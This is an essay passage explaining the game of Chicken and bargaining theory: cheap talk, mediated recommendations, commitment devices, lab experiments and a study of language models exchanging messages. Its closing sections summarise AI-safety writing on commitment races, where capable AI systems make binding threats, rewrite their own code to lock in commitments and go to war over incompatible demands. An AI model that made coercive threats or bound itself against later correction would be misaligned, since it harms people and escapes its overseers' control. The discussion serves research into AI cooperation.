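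In their example, two firms each decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90 and returns 100 if both firms do it, but there is a one in five chance that Firm 1 faces a cost of 110 and so will never invest. Without talk, Firm 2's expected gain from investing is at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10, so neither firm invests. If Firm 1 can announce its cost first, the outcome depends on how each firm's investment affects the other. If a firm loses 1 whenever the other invests, a high-cost Firm 1 tells the truth, because it doesn't want Firm 2 to invest, and low-cost firms can then invest together. But if a firm gains 1 whenever the other invests, a high-cost Firm 1 would claim to have low costs. Firm 2 can no longer believe the claim, so neither firm invests, even though joint investment would now be worth more to both.

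Aumann's objection is at least as serious for the drivers. Hunters who trust each other's promises both get their best outcome, so they have a reason to take the risk, whereas a driver who trusts an announcement of Straight swerves and gets only 2.

Baliga (2023), in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, considers messages from a third party. Two leaders each decide whether to be aggressive, and neither knows how costly aggression would be for the other. An extremist group in one country knows its own leader's cost and can send public messages. When the payoffs resemble Chicken, a hawkish group can't convey any information, because it always wants the foreign leader to back down and its own to press ahead. It would send whichever message had that effect, true or not.

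Pacifists can convey information by protesting because a protest has a drawback for them. It makes their own leader back down, but it also encourages the foreign leader to be aggressive. They therefore protest only when their leader would otherwise be aggressive but is still willing to back down. If they don't protest, the foreign leader learns that their leader is not of this kind and also becomes bolder. The pacifists' country ends up yielding more often, and peace on both sides may become less likely.

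### Private recommendations

In 1974 Aumann found that players can do better if they act on related signals that neither can see in full. Imagine a mediator with three cards, marked "both swerve", "only Driver 1 swerves" and "only Driver 2 swerves". The mediator draws a card at random and privately tells each driver whether to swerve, but not what the other driver was told. Both drivers know what the three cards are, and either can ignore the advice.

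Suppose Driver 2 will follow the advice. If Driver 1 hears "Straight", Driver 2 must have heard "Swerve", so Driver 1 gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. If Driver 1 hears "Swerve", there are two equally likely cards, one for each thing Driver 2 might have heard. Driver 1 can then expect

- from Swerve: 6 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2 = 4
- from Straight: 7 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 3.5

Obeying is better in both cases, and the same is true for Driver 2. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, meaning that each player does best to follow their own signal as long as the others follow theirs. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than the 4.67 from the mixed equilibrium, and they never crash.

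The arrangement works because the drivers don't know which card the mediator drew. If both could see the "both swerve" card, each would go Straight. A driver who is told only "Swerve" knows the other may have been told "Straight", so he follows the instruction, and this allows both drivers to swerve sometimes.

The mediator can do better still by drawing "both swerve" more often. Let s be the probability of that card, and give the other two cards a probability of (1 − s)/2 each. For a driver who hears "Swerve", going Straight gains 1 if the other heard "Swerve" too and loses 2 if the other heard "Straight". Weighting these by the probabilities of the cards, the driver obeys if

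s × 1 ≤ (1 − s)/2 × 2

So s can be at most 1/2. Each driver expects 6s + 4.5(1 − s), which rises with s, so the best symmetric scheme has s = 1/2 and gives each driver 5.25. Adding a card that told both to go Straight would lower this. At s = 1/2, a driver told to swerve thinks the other is 2/3 likely to swerve, as in the mixed equilibrium, and so expects 14/3, the same as without talk or a signal. A driver who agreed to yield in open talk would get 2.

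Some correlated equilibria are worse for the drivers than having no signal. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to go straight, and so crash, with probability 1/5, and otherwise picks one at random to yield. A driver who hears "Straight" then knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other heard "Swerve", which is just enough to make obeying worthwhile. Each driver's expected payoff is only 3.6.

Aumann argued in his 1987 paper that rational players will be in some correlated equilibrium, with or without a mediator, if they start from the same beliefs about the probabilities of everything that might influence them. The economist Faruk Gul objected that this assumption of shared beliefs is hard to justify. His objection largely disappears when a mediator announces the odds beforehand, but it still applies to two strangers who have each formed their own view of the situation.

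### Is a coin toss better than silence?

Without a mediator, the drivers could toss a coin that both can see, with Driver 1 yielding on heads and Driver 2 on tails. Before the toss, neither driver cares which side is theirs, so agreeing on what heads means is a pure coordination problem. Either result puts them in one of the two pure equilibria, so neither gains by ignoring it if the other complies.

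The table compares the coin toss with the other arrangements in the running example.

| How the drivers decide | Both swerve | One swerves | Crash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mixed play | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Public coin toss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Three equally likely cards | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Best symmetric cards | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |

The coin toss leaves both drivers worse off than silence because it prevents mutual swerving as well as the crash. The rule that whoever arrives first goes first leaves them worse off for the same reason.

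This result depends on the payoffs. When X is 0, a coin toss beats the mixed equilibrium if C is less than (W² + Y²)/(W + Y). In the running example, C is 6, just above the threshold of 53/9, or about 5.89. If mutual swerving were worth 5.8 instead, the mixed equilibrium would give each driver an expected 4.375, less than the coin toss would.

In the bargaining game with demands of 60 and 40, the payoffs are W = 60, C = 50, Y = 40 and X = 0. Because C is below the threshold of 52, the coin toss does better than the mixed equilibrium, giving each player 50 on average instead of 48. A mediator could not improve on the coin toss, because the players share 100 whenever they avoid a breakdown, and the coin toss always avoids one.

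These players would both agree to toss a coin, but they wouldn't reach the same result by announcing their demands. Under Farrell's convention, a player whose opponent announces 60 gets 40 by announcing 40, but gets the 48 from the mixed equilibrium by also announcing 60. Both therefore announce 60. The coin works because the players accept it before they know who will lose. Once it lands, the loser would like to reopen the question, perhaps by claiming not to have seen the result, so the toss needs to be one that nobody can plausibly deny having seen.

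### Doing without a mediator

Private signals can come from a chance event instead of a person. In Aumann's original scheme, the event has three equally likely results, A, B and C. Driver 1 can see only whether A happened, and Driver 2 only whether C happened. Each goes Straight after seeing their own letter and swerves otherwise, which has the same effect as the three equally likely cards. The drivers still need an event that each of them can see only in this partial way.

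Blume reviews several attempts to replace the mediator with conversation. The mathematician Imre Bárány showed that four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium by talking, provided some can talk without the others hearing. This method doesn't work for two players, because both hear every message. Some researchers therefore let the two exchange urns as well as words. Others assume that the players have limited computing power, which makes it possible to hide information in messages both can see.

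In Blume's own proposal, the players sometimes fail to understand each other. Pam, a physician, and Leo, a lawyer, play Chicken with payoffs of 5 for winning, 4 for the compromise, 2 for yielding and 0 for the crash. Each randomly picks one of two terms from their own profession, and they say their terms at the same time. Together, the two terms work like a coin toss that decides who goes Straight. But each player has a one in three chance of not understanding the other's vocabulary, and a player who can't tell the result swerves.

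The loser of this toss always swerves. The winner goes Straight two times in three and otherwise swerves out of confusion. This matches the result with three equally likely cards, so each player expects 11/3, or about 3.67. With perfect understanding, they could get at most 3.5 each. The gains and losses from switching actions are the same in the running example as in this game, so the same misunderstandings would give our two drivers 5 each. Blume shows that more elaborate conversations of this kind can produce every correlated equilibrium of Chicken, including the bad ones.

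The confusion has to be genuine, however, because a player who wins the toss and understands it wants to go Straight, and a player who could learn the other's vocabulary before the next game would have a reason to do so. Blume assumes that nobody learns anything during the conversation. The result is best seen as a proof that open talk is less limited than theorists had thought, rather than as a practical way to negotiate.

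### How people use messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) let players in a symmetric Battle of the Sexes say which action they planned to take. They compared no communication with a message from one player, simultaneous messages from both, and three successive rounds of simultaneous messages. Communication significantly increased how often players reached an equilibrium, and one-way messages worked best. When both players sent messages, the messages often conflicted.

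Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, ran a similar test on Chicken and compared the effect of talk with that of seeing what the opponent did in the previous round. The payoffs were 80 for winning, 70 for both swerving, 50 for yielding and 40 for the crash, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning a dollar. In each session, 20 people played ten rounds, each against a new opponent. From the second round on, the experimenters picked one member of each pair at random. In some sessions, that player sent the opponent a message about what they intended to do. In others, the opponent saw what that player had done in the previous round.

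The paper gives the rates of swerving and of exactly one player swerving, from which we can work out the rest.

| | Both swerve | One swerves | Crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 25% | 50% | 25% | 60 |
| No information | 30.0% | 47.5% | 22.5% | 60.9 |
| One player sends a message | 29.8% | 53.3% | 17.0% | 62.2 |
| One player's last action is visible | 41.5% | 43.8% | 14.8% | 63.4 |

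Messages helped a little to settle who yields. They significantly raised the share of pairs in which exactly one player swerved, but the increase in payoffs was not statistically significant. Seeing the opponent's last action instead led more pairs to the compromise and raised payoffs significantly above those in the sessions without information. A public coin toss would have given each player 65 on average, more than players achieved under any of these conditions.

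The messages fit the theory less well. In 212 of the 360 messages, the sender announced Swerve. A listener who believed this should have gone Straight, but 62% of those who heard it swerved too. Listeners who heard Straight should all have swerved if they believed it, but only 30% did. Some players may have treated Swerve as an offer to compromise and Straight as a provocation. Duffy and Feltovich warn that the difference between these two rates was not statistically significant, because it varied across the few sessions they ran.

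Listeners had little reason to believe either message. People who announced Swerve swerved 62% of the time, but people who announced Straight also swerved 57% of the time. Overall, only 54% of messages in Chicken were true. Past actions were a better guide, since 67% of players repeated what their opponent had seen them do. In the Stag Hunt, where a message passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, 89% of messages were true, and they predicted behaviour better than past actions did.

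### How people treat recommendations

In theory, a mediator can achieve more than talk can, but only if people follow the advice. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, privately recommended actions to people playing Chicken. A player earned 48 for going straight while the other swerved, 39 if both swerved, 9 for swerving alone and 3 if neither swerved. The researchers told both players to swerve a quarter of the time and only one to swerve the rest of the time. If everyone had obeyed, each player would have averaged 31.1, compared with 28.5 if a coin toss had decided who swerved and 21 in the mixed equilibrium.

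People followed the recommendations roughly 80% of the time. They earned more than in the mixed equilibrium but less than they would have if everyone had followed the recommendations. To find out why people sometimes disobeyed, Cason and Sharma had some of them play against robots that always followed recommendations. People then followed their own recommendations closely enough to bring about the correlated equilibrium, even when the robot's earnings went to another person. This counts against the idea that they had disobeyed because they cared how the money was shared. Cason and Sharma conclude that people had doubted whether their human opponents would obey.

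The scheme left little room for such doubts, because a player who heard "Swerve" could expect 21 from either obeying or going Straight. Even slight uncertainty about the opponent might have changed the player's decision. A more cautious mediator would recommend mutual swerving less often than theory allows. That would lower both players' expected payoffs, but it would make obeying "Swerve" better than going Straight.

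Players might also follow recommendations simply because an experimenter made them, or because obedience pays well. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, ran an experiment to separate these explanations. Their version of Chicken paid 9, 7, 3 and 0, which gives each player an expected payoff of 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium. People played repeatedly against changing opponents and received recommendations in half of the rounds. Each group faced one of four recommendation schemes.

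| Scheme | Both swerve | One swerves | Crash | Each expects if both obey | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Good | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | Yes |
| Bad | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Very good | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 6.8 | No |

The "Nash" scheme amounts to a coin toss. The "very good" scheme gives the highest payoff if both players obey, but a player told to swerve knows the other is 8/9 likely to swerve too, and so can expect 8 from going straight and about 6.6 from obeying. People would have followed all four schemes if they obeyed out of politeness, and the "very good" scheme most if they cared only about the payoff from joint obedience.

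Players followed the "Nash" and "good" schemes more often than the other two, so recommendations worked best when obeying was in each player's interest and the scheme as a whole paid more than playing without one. The "bad" scheme's results show that being a correlated equilibrium isn't enough to make players follow a scheme. No group obeyed all the time, however. Without recommendations, people behaved roughly as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

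### Language models that exchange messages

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, let language models communicate in four games, including Snowdrift, which is Chicken with a different story. Two travellers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other cleared it. A traveller gets 5 if the other clears it alone, 3 if they share the work, 1 for clearing it alone and 0 if neither does. In the mixed equilibrium, each traveller helps only a third of the time and gets 1.67 on average. Tossing a coin to decide who clears the road would give each 3 on average, so a pair that used its messages well could gain a lot.

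The study covered GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself. The researchers told each copy to be either cooperative or selfish, without telling it the other's instructions. Some pairs exchanged messages in English and some played in silence. Others could send only ten numbers, with no agreed meaning. For comparison, the researchers also asked some models for random numbers and showed others random numbers from a separate program. Whenever there were messages, both copies saw them before choosing. In total, the researchers ran 26,880 matches across the four games, some lasting one round and others ten.

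In single games of Snowdrift, messages made no discernible difference to GPT-4o's choices. The personality given in its instructions mattered much more. Mistral Large followed its assigned personality so closely that two selfish copies nearly always left the road blocked, whether or not they had exchanged messages first.

Messages did change behaviour elsewhere, but not in a consistent direction. In the last of ten rounds of Snowdrift, pairs of one cooperative and one selfish copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to help 33% of the time after seeing random numbers from outside. They helped 8% of the time after exchanging messages in English or numbers they had chosen themselves. In single games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking in English made selfish copies of GPT-4o more cooperative and selfish copies of DeepSeek-V3 less cooperative.

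The models' choices sometimes depended on the numbers they received. Buscemi and colleagues tested for this link separately in each combination of model, game, personalities and number format. In single games, they found it in 21 of 60 combinations when the models had been told to communicate, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from outside. They found it even when the models produced supposedly random numbers, in 23 of 57 combinations. Such a link doesn't mean that the two copies understood the numbers in the same way.

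Many of the numbers were payoffs from the game. In 18 of 50 single games of Snowdrift between a cooperative and a selfish copy of GPT-4o, the cooperative copy sent ten 3s and the selfish copy replied with ten 5s. A player gets 3 for sharing the work and 5 for leaving it to the other player. The exchange looks much like two drivers announcing the outcome each prefers.

In one ten-round game, such an exchange of messages did little to settle who would yield. The selfish copy sent ten 5s every round and refused to help in nine rounds. The cooperative copy mostly sent 3s and cleared the road alone in six rounds. But it sometimes refused to help after sending the same ten 3s, so its message didn't show whether it would help. In three of the last five rounds, neither copy helped.

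The researchers gave the models personalities in their instructions, which limits what we can infer about how the models would otherwise behave, and the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024. They also didn't offer the models a coin toss or private recommendations, the two devices that in theory work better than free talk in this game.

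## What happens when a player can commit first?

In Chicken, a driver who announces "I'm going Straight" can still swerve, so the announcement alone has little effect. It would be more convincing if the driver could no longer swerve. A commitment removes or penalises a player's own option to back down, and it is credible if the other player can see that it holds. In his 1956 essay, Schelling argued that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining because a bargainer can gain from such a commitment.

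### Giving up an option

Consider again the buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house that the seller would give up for $16,000. The buyer can insist on paying only $16,000, but the seller knows that he could pay more. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would have left him $3,000 better off than no sale, but with the bet it leaves him $2,000 worse off. If the seller knows about the bet, she has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

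Schelling applied the same reasoning to cars. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the second driver realises this, the second driver has to yield. Lawyers ask which party to an accident had the "last clear chance" to prevent it, and Schelling described commitment as a way of leaving that chance to the other side.

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, gave the idea its best-known form. Brewminate (2025) credits him with suggesting in the 1960s that a driver should reach high speed and then throw the steering wheel out of the window. The New Statesman notes that a driver might also pretend to be drunk. Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". In a passage reproduced by the Hudson Institute, which he founded, he explained that people can gain a rational advantage by acting irrationally, or just by being expected to.

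Once Driver 1's steering wheel has gone, only one row of the payoff table is left.

| | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Straight** | **7, 2** | 0, 0 |

Once Driver 1 has committed to Straight, Driver 2 gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going Straight, so Driver 2 swerves. The original game had three equilibria, but the commitment leaves only one outcome. Driver 1 gets 7 instead of the 4.67 expected in the mixed equilibrium. Losing the option to swerve helps Driver 1 because it changes what Driver 2 does, whereas losing an option can't help someone who is deciding alone.

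### What a commitment needs

The commitment has to be irreversible, or at least too expensive to reverse. Schelling noticed that the seller could undo the buyer's bet that he wouldn't pay more than $16,000. The seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing. Schelling also suggested, not very seriously, that right of way on the road should go to the first driver who becomes fully and visibly insured. That driver no longer has a reason to avoid an accident, and no company will then insure the other.

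Driver 2 also has to see the commitment in time. If Driver 2 is looking elsewhere, throwing out the wheel is the same as choosing Straight in the original game, except that Driver 1 can no longer swerve. The commitment is equally useless if Driver 2 has already thrown out their own wheel.

Finally, the other driver has to understand what the missing wheel means, but doesn't have to be certain. In the running example, Driver 2 should swerve if the chance that Driver 1 will go Straight is above one in three. Even a doubtful commitment is effective when a crash would be terrible, since with a crash payoff of −100, a 1% chance is enough.

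Real negotiators can rarely commit as clearly as a driver who throws away the steering wheel. Schelling described union officials who persuade their members that the company can afford a wage of $2, so that accepting $1.60 would put the officials' positions at risk. A government can send negotiators abroad bound by a law that its legislature won't meet in time to change. Both sides may be unsure how strong such a commitment is, and the opponent may be able to make one too.

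### When both drivers can try

Suppose each driver can try to commit to Straight before the game starts, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability q. Each driver decides whether to try without knowing the other's decision, and then both see who succeeded. If both succeeded, they crash. If only one did, the other swerves. If neither did, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth v = 14/3 to each.

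Now suppose Driver 2 is going to try. If Driver 2's attempt fails, a successful commitment gains Driver 1 W − v, because Driver 1 gets 7 instead of 4.67. If Driver 2's attempt succeeds, Driver 1's own success costs Y − X, because Driver 1 crashes instead of yielding. Driver 1 should therefore try if

(1 − q)(W − v) > q(Y − X)

Rearranging, both drivers trying is an equilibrium when

q < (W − v) / ((W − v) + (Y − X))

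In the running example, W − v is 7/3 and Y − X is 2, so the threshold is 7/13, or about 54%. The next table shows what the drivers can expect when q is 0.5.

| | Driver 2 tries | Driver 2 doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 tries** | **3.42, 3.42** | 5.83, 3.33 |
| **Driver 1 doesn't try** | 3.33, 5.83 | 4.67, 4.67 |

Trying to commit is better for each driver whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither could try. The drivers therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma before they play Chicken. When both try, both succeed 25% of the time and crash. Neither succeeds another 25% of the time, and a ninth of those cases also end in a crash. The overall chance of a crash is about 28%, compared with 11% when nobody can commit.

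If attempts to commit succeed more than 54% of the time, a driver who expects the other to try should hold back. When attempts always succeed (q = 1), a driver gets 7 for committing alone, 4.67 if neither commits, 2 if only the other does and 0 if both do. Those payoffs are in the order that defines Chicken, so the drivers are now playing Chicken over whether to commit. In one equilibrium only Driver 1 tries, and in another only Driver 2 does, so they still have to work out which of them it will be.

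In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver tries to commit just often enough to end up committed with probability 7/13, so the chance of a crash stops rising once q passes 7/13.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Each driver tries | Probability of a crash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11% | 4.67 |
| 10% | Always | 10% | 4.59 |
| 50% | Always | 28% | 3.42 |
| 90% | 60% of the time | 31% | 3.23 |
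| 100% | 54% of the time | 31% | 3.23 |

A very unreliable commitment device slightly reduces the number of crashes, because it occasionally settles who yields and almost never works for both drivers at once. The drivers are still worse off on average, because they less often reach the compromise in which both swerve.

With the crash payoff at −100, the reliability threshold falls from 54% to about 1%. With any device above that threshold, drivers in the symmetric equilibrium crash about once in 5,150 games, roughly twice as often as without commitment. Drivers seldom try to commit when a crash is this bad. Schelling anticipated this effect when he wrote that the possibility of simultaneous commitment "becomes itself a deterrent to the taking of commitments".

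### When backing down is possible but costly

Most commitments, like the buyer's bet, penalize backing down but don't make it impossible. Suppose only Driver 1 faces a penalty for swerving. If the penalty is more than 2, Driver 1 does better by going straight whatever Driver 2 does, so Driver 2 swerves. If both drivers face a penalty of 3, their payoffs become 7 for winning, 3 for both swerving, −1 for yielding and 0 for the crash. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they crash every time, even though both can still swerve. If both face a penalty of 1, the game is still Chicken, but in the mixed equilibrium each driver now swerves only a third of the time, and they crash in 44% of games.

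Economists have built several models of bargainers who can commit in this way. The models predict different rates at which both sides commit to incompatible demands, mainly because they use different assumptions about what a bargainer can demand and the penalty for backing down.

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models two bargainers who each make a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns the cost of backing down and then decides whether to do so. Dutta reports that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement, and that if high costs are likely, there are usually equilibria without disagreement.

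Counterintuitively, both drivers try to commit only when such attempts are fairly unreliable. A bargainer who thinks the other will probably be able to back down is tempted to ask for too much.

In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model, attempting a commitment slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff, and nobody can break a successful commitment. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, both bargainers try to claim the entire pie, and they end in conflict with probability q². For example, if attempts succeed 90% of the time, conflict occurs 81% of the time.

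*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) explains why no player in such a model makes a moderate demand. A player wastes money by committing to a share no bigger than the one they would get anyway. Once both sides have ruled out such commitments, a demand for 80% conflicts with any commitment by the other side, just as a demand for 100% does, and it wins less if the other side is flexible.

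The drivers try to commit less readily once q passes 54%, but these bargainers don't. Someone who yields to a demand for the whole pie gets nothing, the same as in a conflict, so Y − X is zero and the threshold in the drivers' formula rises to 1. If attempts never fail, a bargainer who is sure the other will commit has no reason to pay for an attempt. Either one side takes everything or, if neither can be sure what the other will do, conflict is very likely.

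*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that wear off at random. Both bargainers start with incompatible commitments and wait until one lapses, so the conflict delays agreement instead of causing a permanent breakdown. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms.

#### Demands that leave the other side room

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) describes a model in which collisions are much easier to avoid. Two players make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player decides whether to accept the other's offer and take a penalty that rises with the amount conceded. If neither accepts, they make new demands in the next round.

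In this model, an extreme demand strengthens the opponent. Suppose the players are about to agree that Player 1 gets everything. Player 2 can ask for a small share instead. Player 1 would rather give up that share than wait another round, while Player 2 would get nothing by backing down and so won't do it. A more moderate demand would leave Player 2 a share to accept, and so a reason to back down.

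Bargainers who know each other well, and who would drop any arrangement that both dislike, make compatible demands immediately. Others may make incompatible demands for several rounds, softening them as they get closer to agreement. Equilibrium limits how long this delay can last.

The model also confirms Schelling's remark about weakness. Suppose both players are equally patient, and backing down costs Player 1 twenty times the amount conceded and Player 2 ten times. Every immediate agreement then gives Player 1 between 64.5% and 67.7% of the pie. If both costs rise in the same proportion, the range narrows towards two thirds. The two drivers in Chicken can't reach a similar division because neither has an option between Swerve and Straight.

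Pei shows that precedent can also moderate bargainers' demands. In the model, two players divide a new pie each round. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand of half or more. Incompatible commitments destroy that round's pie. If both stay flexible, they repeat the most recent division.

In a single round, or when precedents don't depend on what the players do, a player who commits always demands the whole pie. When past concessions set the precedent, staying flexible is dangerous because the other player might take everything, and the loser could then expect nothing in later rounds. Patient players can therefore reach an equilibrium in which both commit to half in almost every round.

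Some conflict remains because each player must occasionally demand everything to keep the other from relaxing. Suppose committing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, each round matters 99% as much as the one before, and the payoff from a share of the pie is its square root. Pei's equations then imply that each player commits to half the pie 97.6% of the time and stays flexible nearly all the rest. They destroy the pie about once in 3,500 rounds. However, Pei proves only that such equilibria exist, and the same game also has wasteful ones.

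### Reputation, excuses and unread messages

Dutta lists several sources of the cost of backing down. Voters may punish a leader who retreats from a public demand, an employer may dismiss a negotiator who does, and almost anyone can lose face. Schelling thought that reputation was sometimes the only means of commitment available. A union that bargains with many companies can say that giving way to one would hurt it with all the others, an argument unavailable to a company that deals only with that union. Reputation also works as a commitment only if others would see the retreat, so the side without an audience may ask for secret talks.

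A committed bargainer who wants to retreat needs an excuse, and the opponent may have good reason to supply one. Dutta describes talks between Canada and the United States from 1985 to 1988 over the waters of the Canadian Arctic. Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters, which left it little room to compromise. In a later round, its negotiators avoided the question of sovereignty, which let them settle for less without openly giving up the claim.

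This kind of rescue is harder when both sides have committed. Both then want to undo the damage, but Schelling pointed out that different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes, so the two sides have to bargain again, this time over who should back down first.

The target of a commitment can also refuse to hear about it. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives who are out of reach, and Schelling half-seriously suggested a law to confine the victim's relatives and friends immediately. In Chicken, a driver who visibly puts on a blindfold removes the other's reason to throw out the wheel. The drivers then play the original game, and each expects 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium. The blindfolded driver would have got only 2 by yielding to a committed opponent.

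A driver who wears a blindfold to avoid seeing the other's commitment has to put it on before the other driver commits, and the other driver has to notice it. As Schelling put it, being out of town "does no good" once the sender has committed to a threat and the messenger is on the way. A bargainer may also pretend not to have received a message, but the sender may not believe it. Refusing to listen therefore has to be early, visible and believable, much like the commitment it is supposed to prevent.

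### Threats that leave something to chance

Governments in a nuclear crisis can't bind themselves the way a driver can by throwing away the steering wheel. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because the war would also destroy the side that started it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* and a later book, Schelling proposed that a government can instead create a risk of disaster that it doesn't fully control, and let that risk continue until the other side gives way. Dixit and colleagues based their model of the Cuban missile crisis on this idea.

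In the running example, suppose Driver 1's steering wheel has a 35% chance of jamming. Both drivers know this, but Driver 2 can't tell whether it has jammed. Driver 2 should swerve, just as if Driver 1 had no steering wheel. This is true even if Driver 1 would swerve whenever possible, because a 35% chance of meeting a car that can't turn is above the one-in-three threshold beyond which swerving is better.

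A steering wheel that might jam is also less dangerous than no wheel. If Driver 2 goes Straight anyway, Driver 1 can still swerve 65% of the time, whereas a driver with no wheel would certainly crash. The worse the crash, the smaller the risk needed to make Driver 2 swerve. With a crash payoff of −100, a 1% chance of jamming is enough.

Small risks add up, however. If two governments went through fifty crises, each with a 1% risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be about 40%. Kahn gave a similar warning, despite his interest in irrational tactics. A 1965 review in The New York Review of Books quoted him as saying that war might become very likely if countries played Chicken "once too often". He also feared that governments would discover only after peace had failed that they could not both stand firm on incompatible positions.

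### The commitment race

If the first to commit wins, each side has a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, describes agents that want to commit as soon as possible and may do so too soon, with disastrous results. These agents choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them "cowards" because they give in to credible threats, even those the other side created on purpose, and "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.

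Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. If two drivers throw out their steering wheels an hour apart and neither sees the other do it, neither commitment can influence the other. An agent that looks before committing may find that it has to yield, so it has a reason to commit without looking. It may even have a reason to commit before thinking, because working out what the other agent is likely to do is also a way of learning about it.

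In the worked model with perfectly reliable commitments, an agent that commits without looking gets 7 if the other looks first and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that looks first gets 2 if the other has already committed and 4.67 if the other also looks first. An agent should therefore commit without looking only if it thinks the other is more than 6/13 (about 46%) likely to look first. If it expects the other to commit without looking, it should look first, even though that means yielding. The race to commit is therefore another game of Chicken, in which looking first is the equivalent of swerving.

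Kokotajlo's main example is a case where haste could cause a disaster even between agents that only want to protect themselves. Two very capable AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each commits to punishing anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These formal rules for dividing the gains from a deal can produce different divisions. When the systems meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

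Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents, who might be expected to foresee this and choose better commitments, would commit sooner than they should. He expects them to weigh haste against the value of further thought. They would all gain by learning more before any of them committed, but each gains individually by committing earlier.

Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers partly with the story of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat, but an AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its own code. He adds that an agent could make many commitments at once by adopting updateless decision theory, which means following the policy it would have chosen before learning its circumstances. He presents all this tentatively and says he isn't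 certain that commitment races are a big problem.

Schelling's essay already contained much of this argument. He explained why the first to commit wins, and how two bargainers reach a stalemate if each commits without knowing that the other has. He saw that a bargainer who can't receive messages has an advantage, and that "genuine ignorance" may be the best protection against a threat. He also imagined a society in which anyone could make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". Bargaining there would consist of making the first firm offer, but if offers travelled by letter, two incompatible ones could cross in the mail.

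Schelling called it "a remarkable institutional fact" that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Kokotajlo's agents come much closer to having one. Kokotajlo's main addition is the pressure to commit before thinking. Schelling's bargainers learn about each other from letters, newspapers and hearsay, so they can think for as long as they like before a message arrives. Kokotajlo's agents may be able to predict one another's decisions without any message, in which case time spent thinking can give the other side an advantage.

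## What do examples about AI bargaining use Chicken to show?

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems go to war because each committed to one idea of a fair division before learning that the other had a different one. Other writers on AI have used Chicken to argue that rational agents can crash, that great intelligence wouldn't prevent it, or that a better theory of decision-making wouldn't either.

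### Dilemmas, superintelligent leaders and blackmail

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate. It presents Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt as social dilemmas, in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates but each player may have a reason not to. One such reason is greed, the gain from defecting against someone who cooperates (W − C in the letters used for the drivers). Another is fear, the loss from cooperating with someone who defects (X − Y). Clifton's payoffs give the following values.

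| | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1 | −9 |

In Chicken, greed is the only obstacle to the compromise. Fear is negative because a driver who meets someone going Straight is better off swerving.

In Clifton's version, a player gets 1 for winning, 0 for the compromise, −1 for yielding and −10 for the crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each player swerves 90% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games on average. If each instead plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, they crash every time. Clifton's point is that neither player has to malfunction for a crash to happen. The example shows only that a crash is possible, and Clifton adds that such small games leave out much of a real conflict, including secrets and long negotiations.

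Clifton also uses the game to ask whether transparency makes AI systems safer. Two countries that watch each other closely are more likely to catch each other building a device that would commit them to an attack. But transparency also makes commitments more useful, because a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. The agenda leaves open which effect is stronger.

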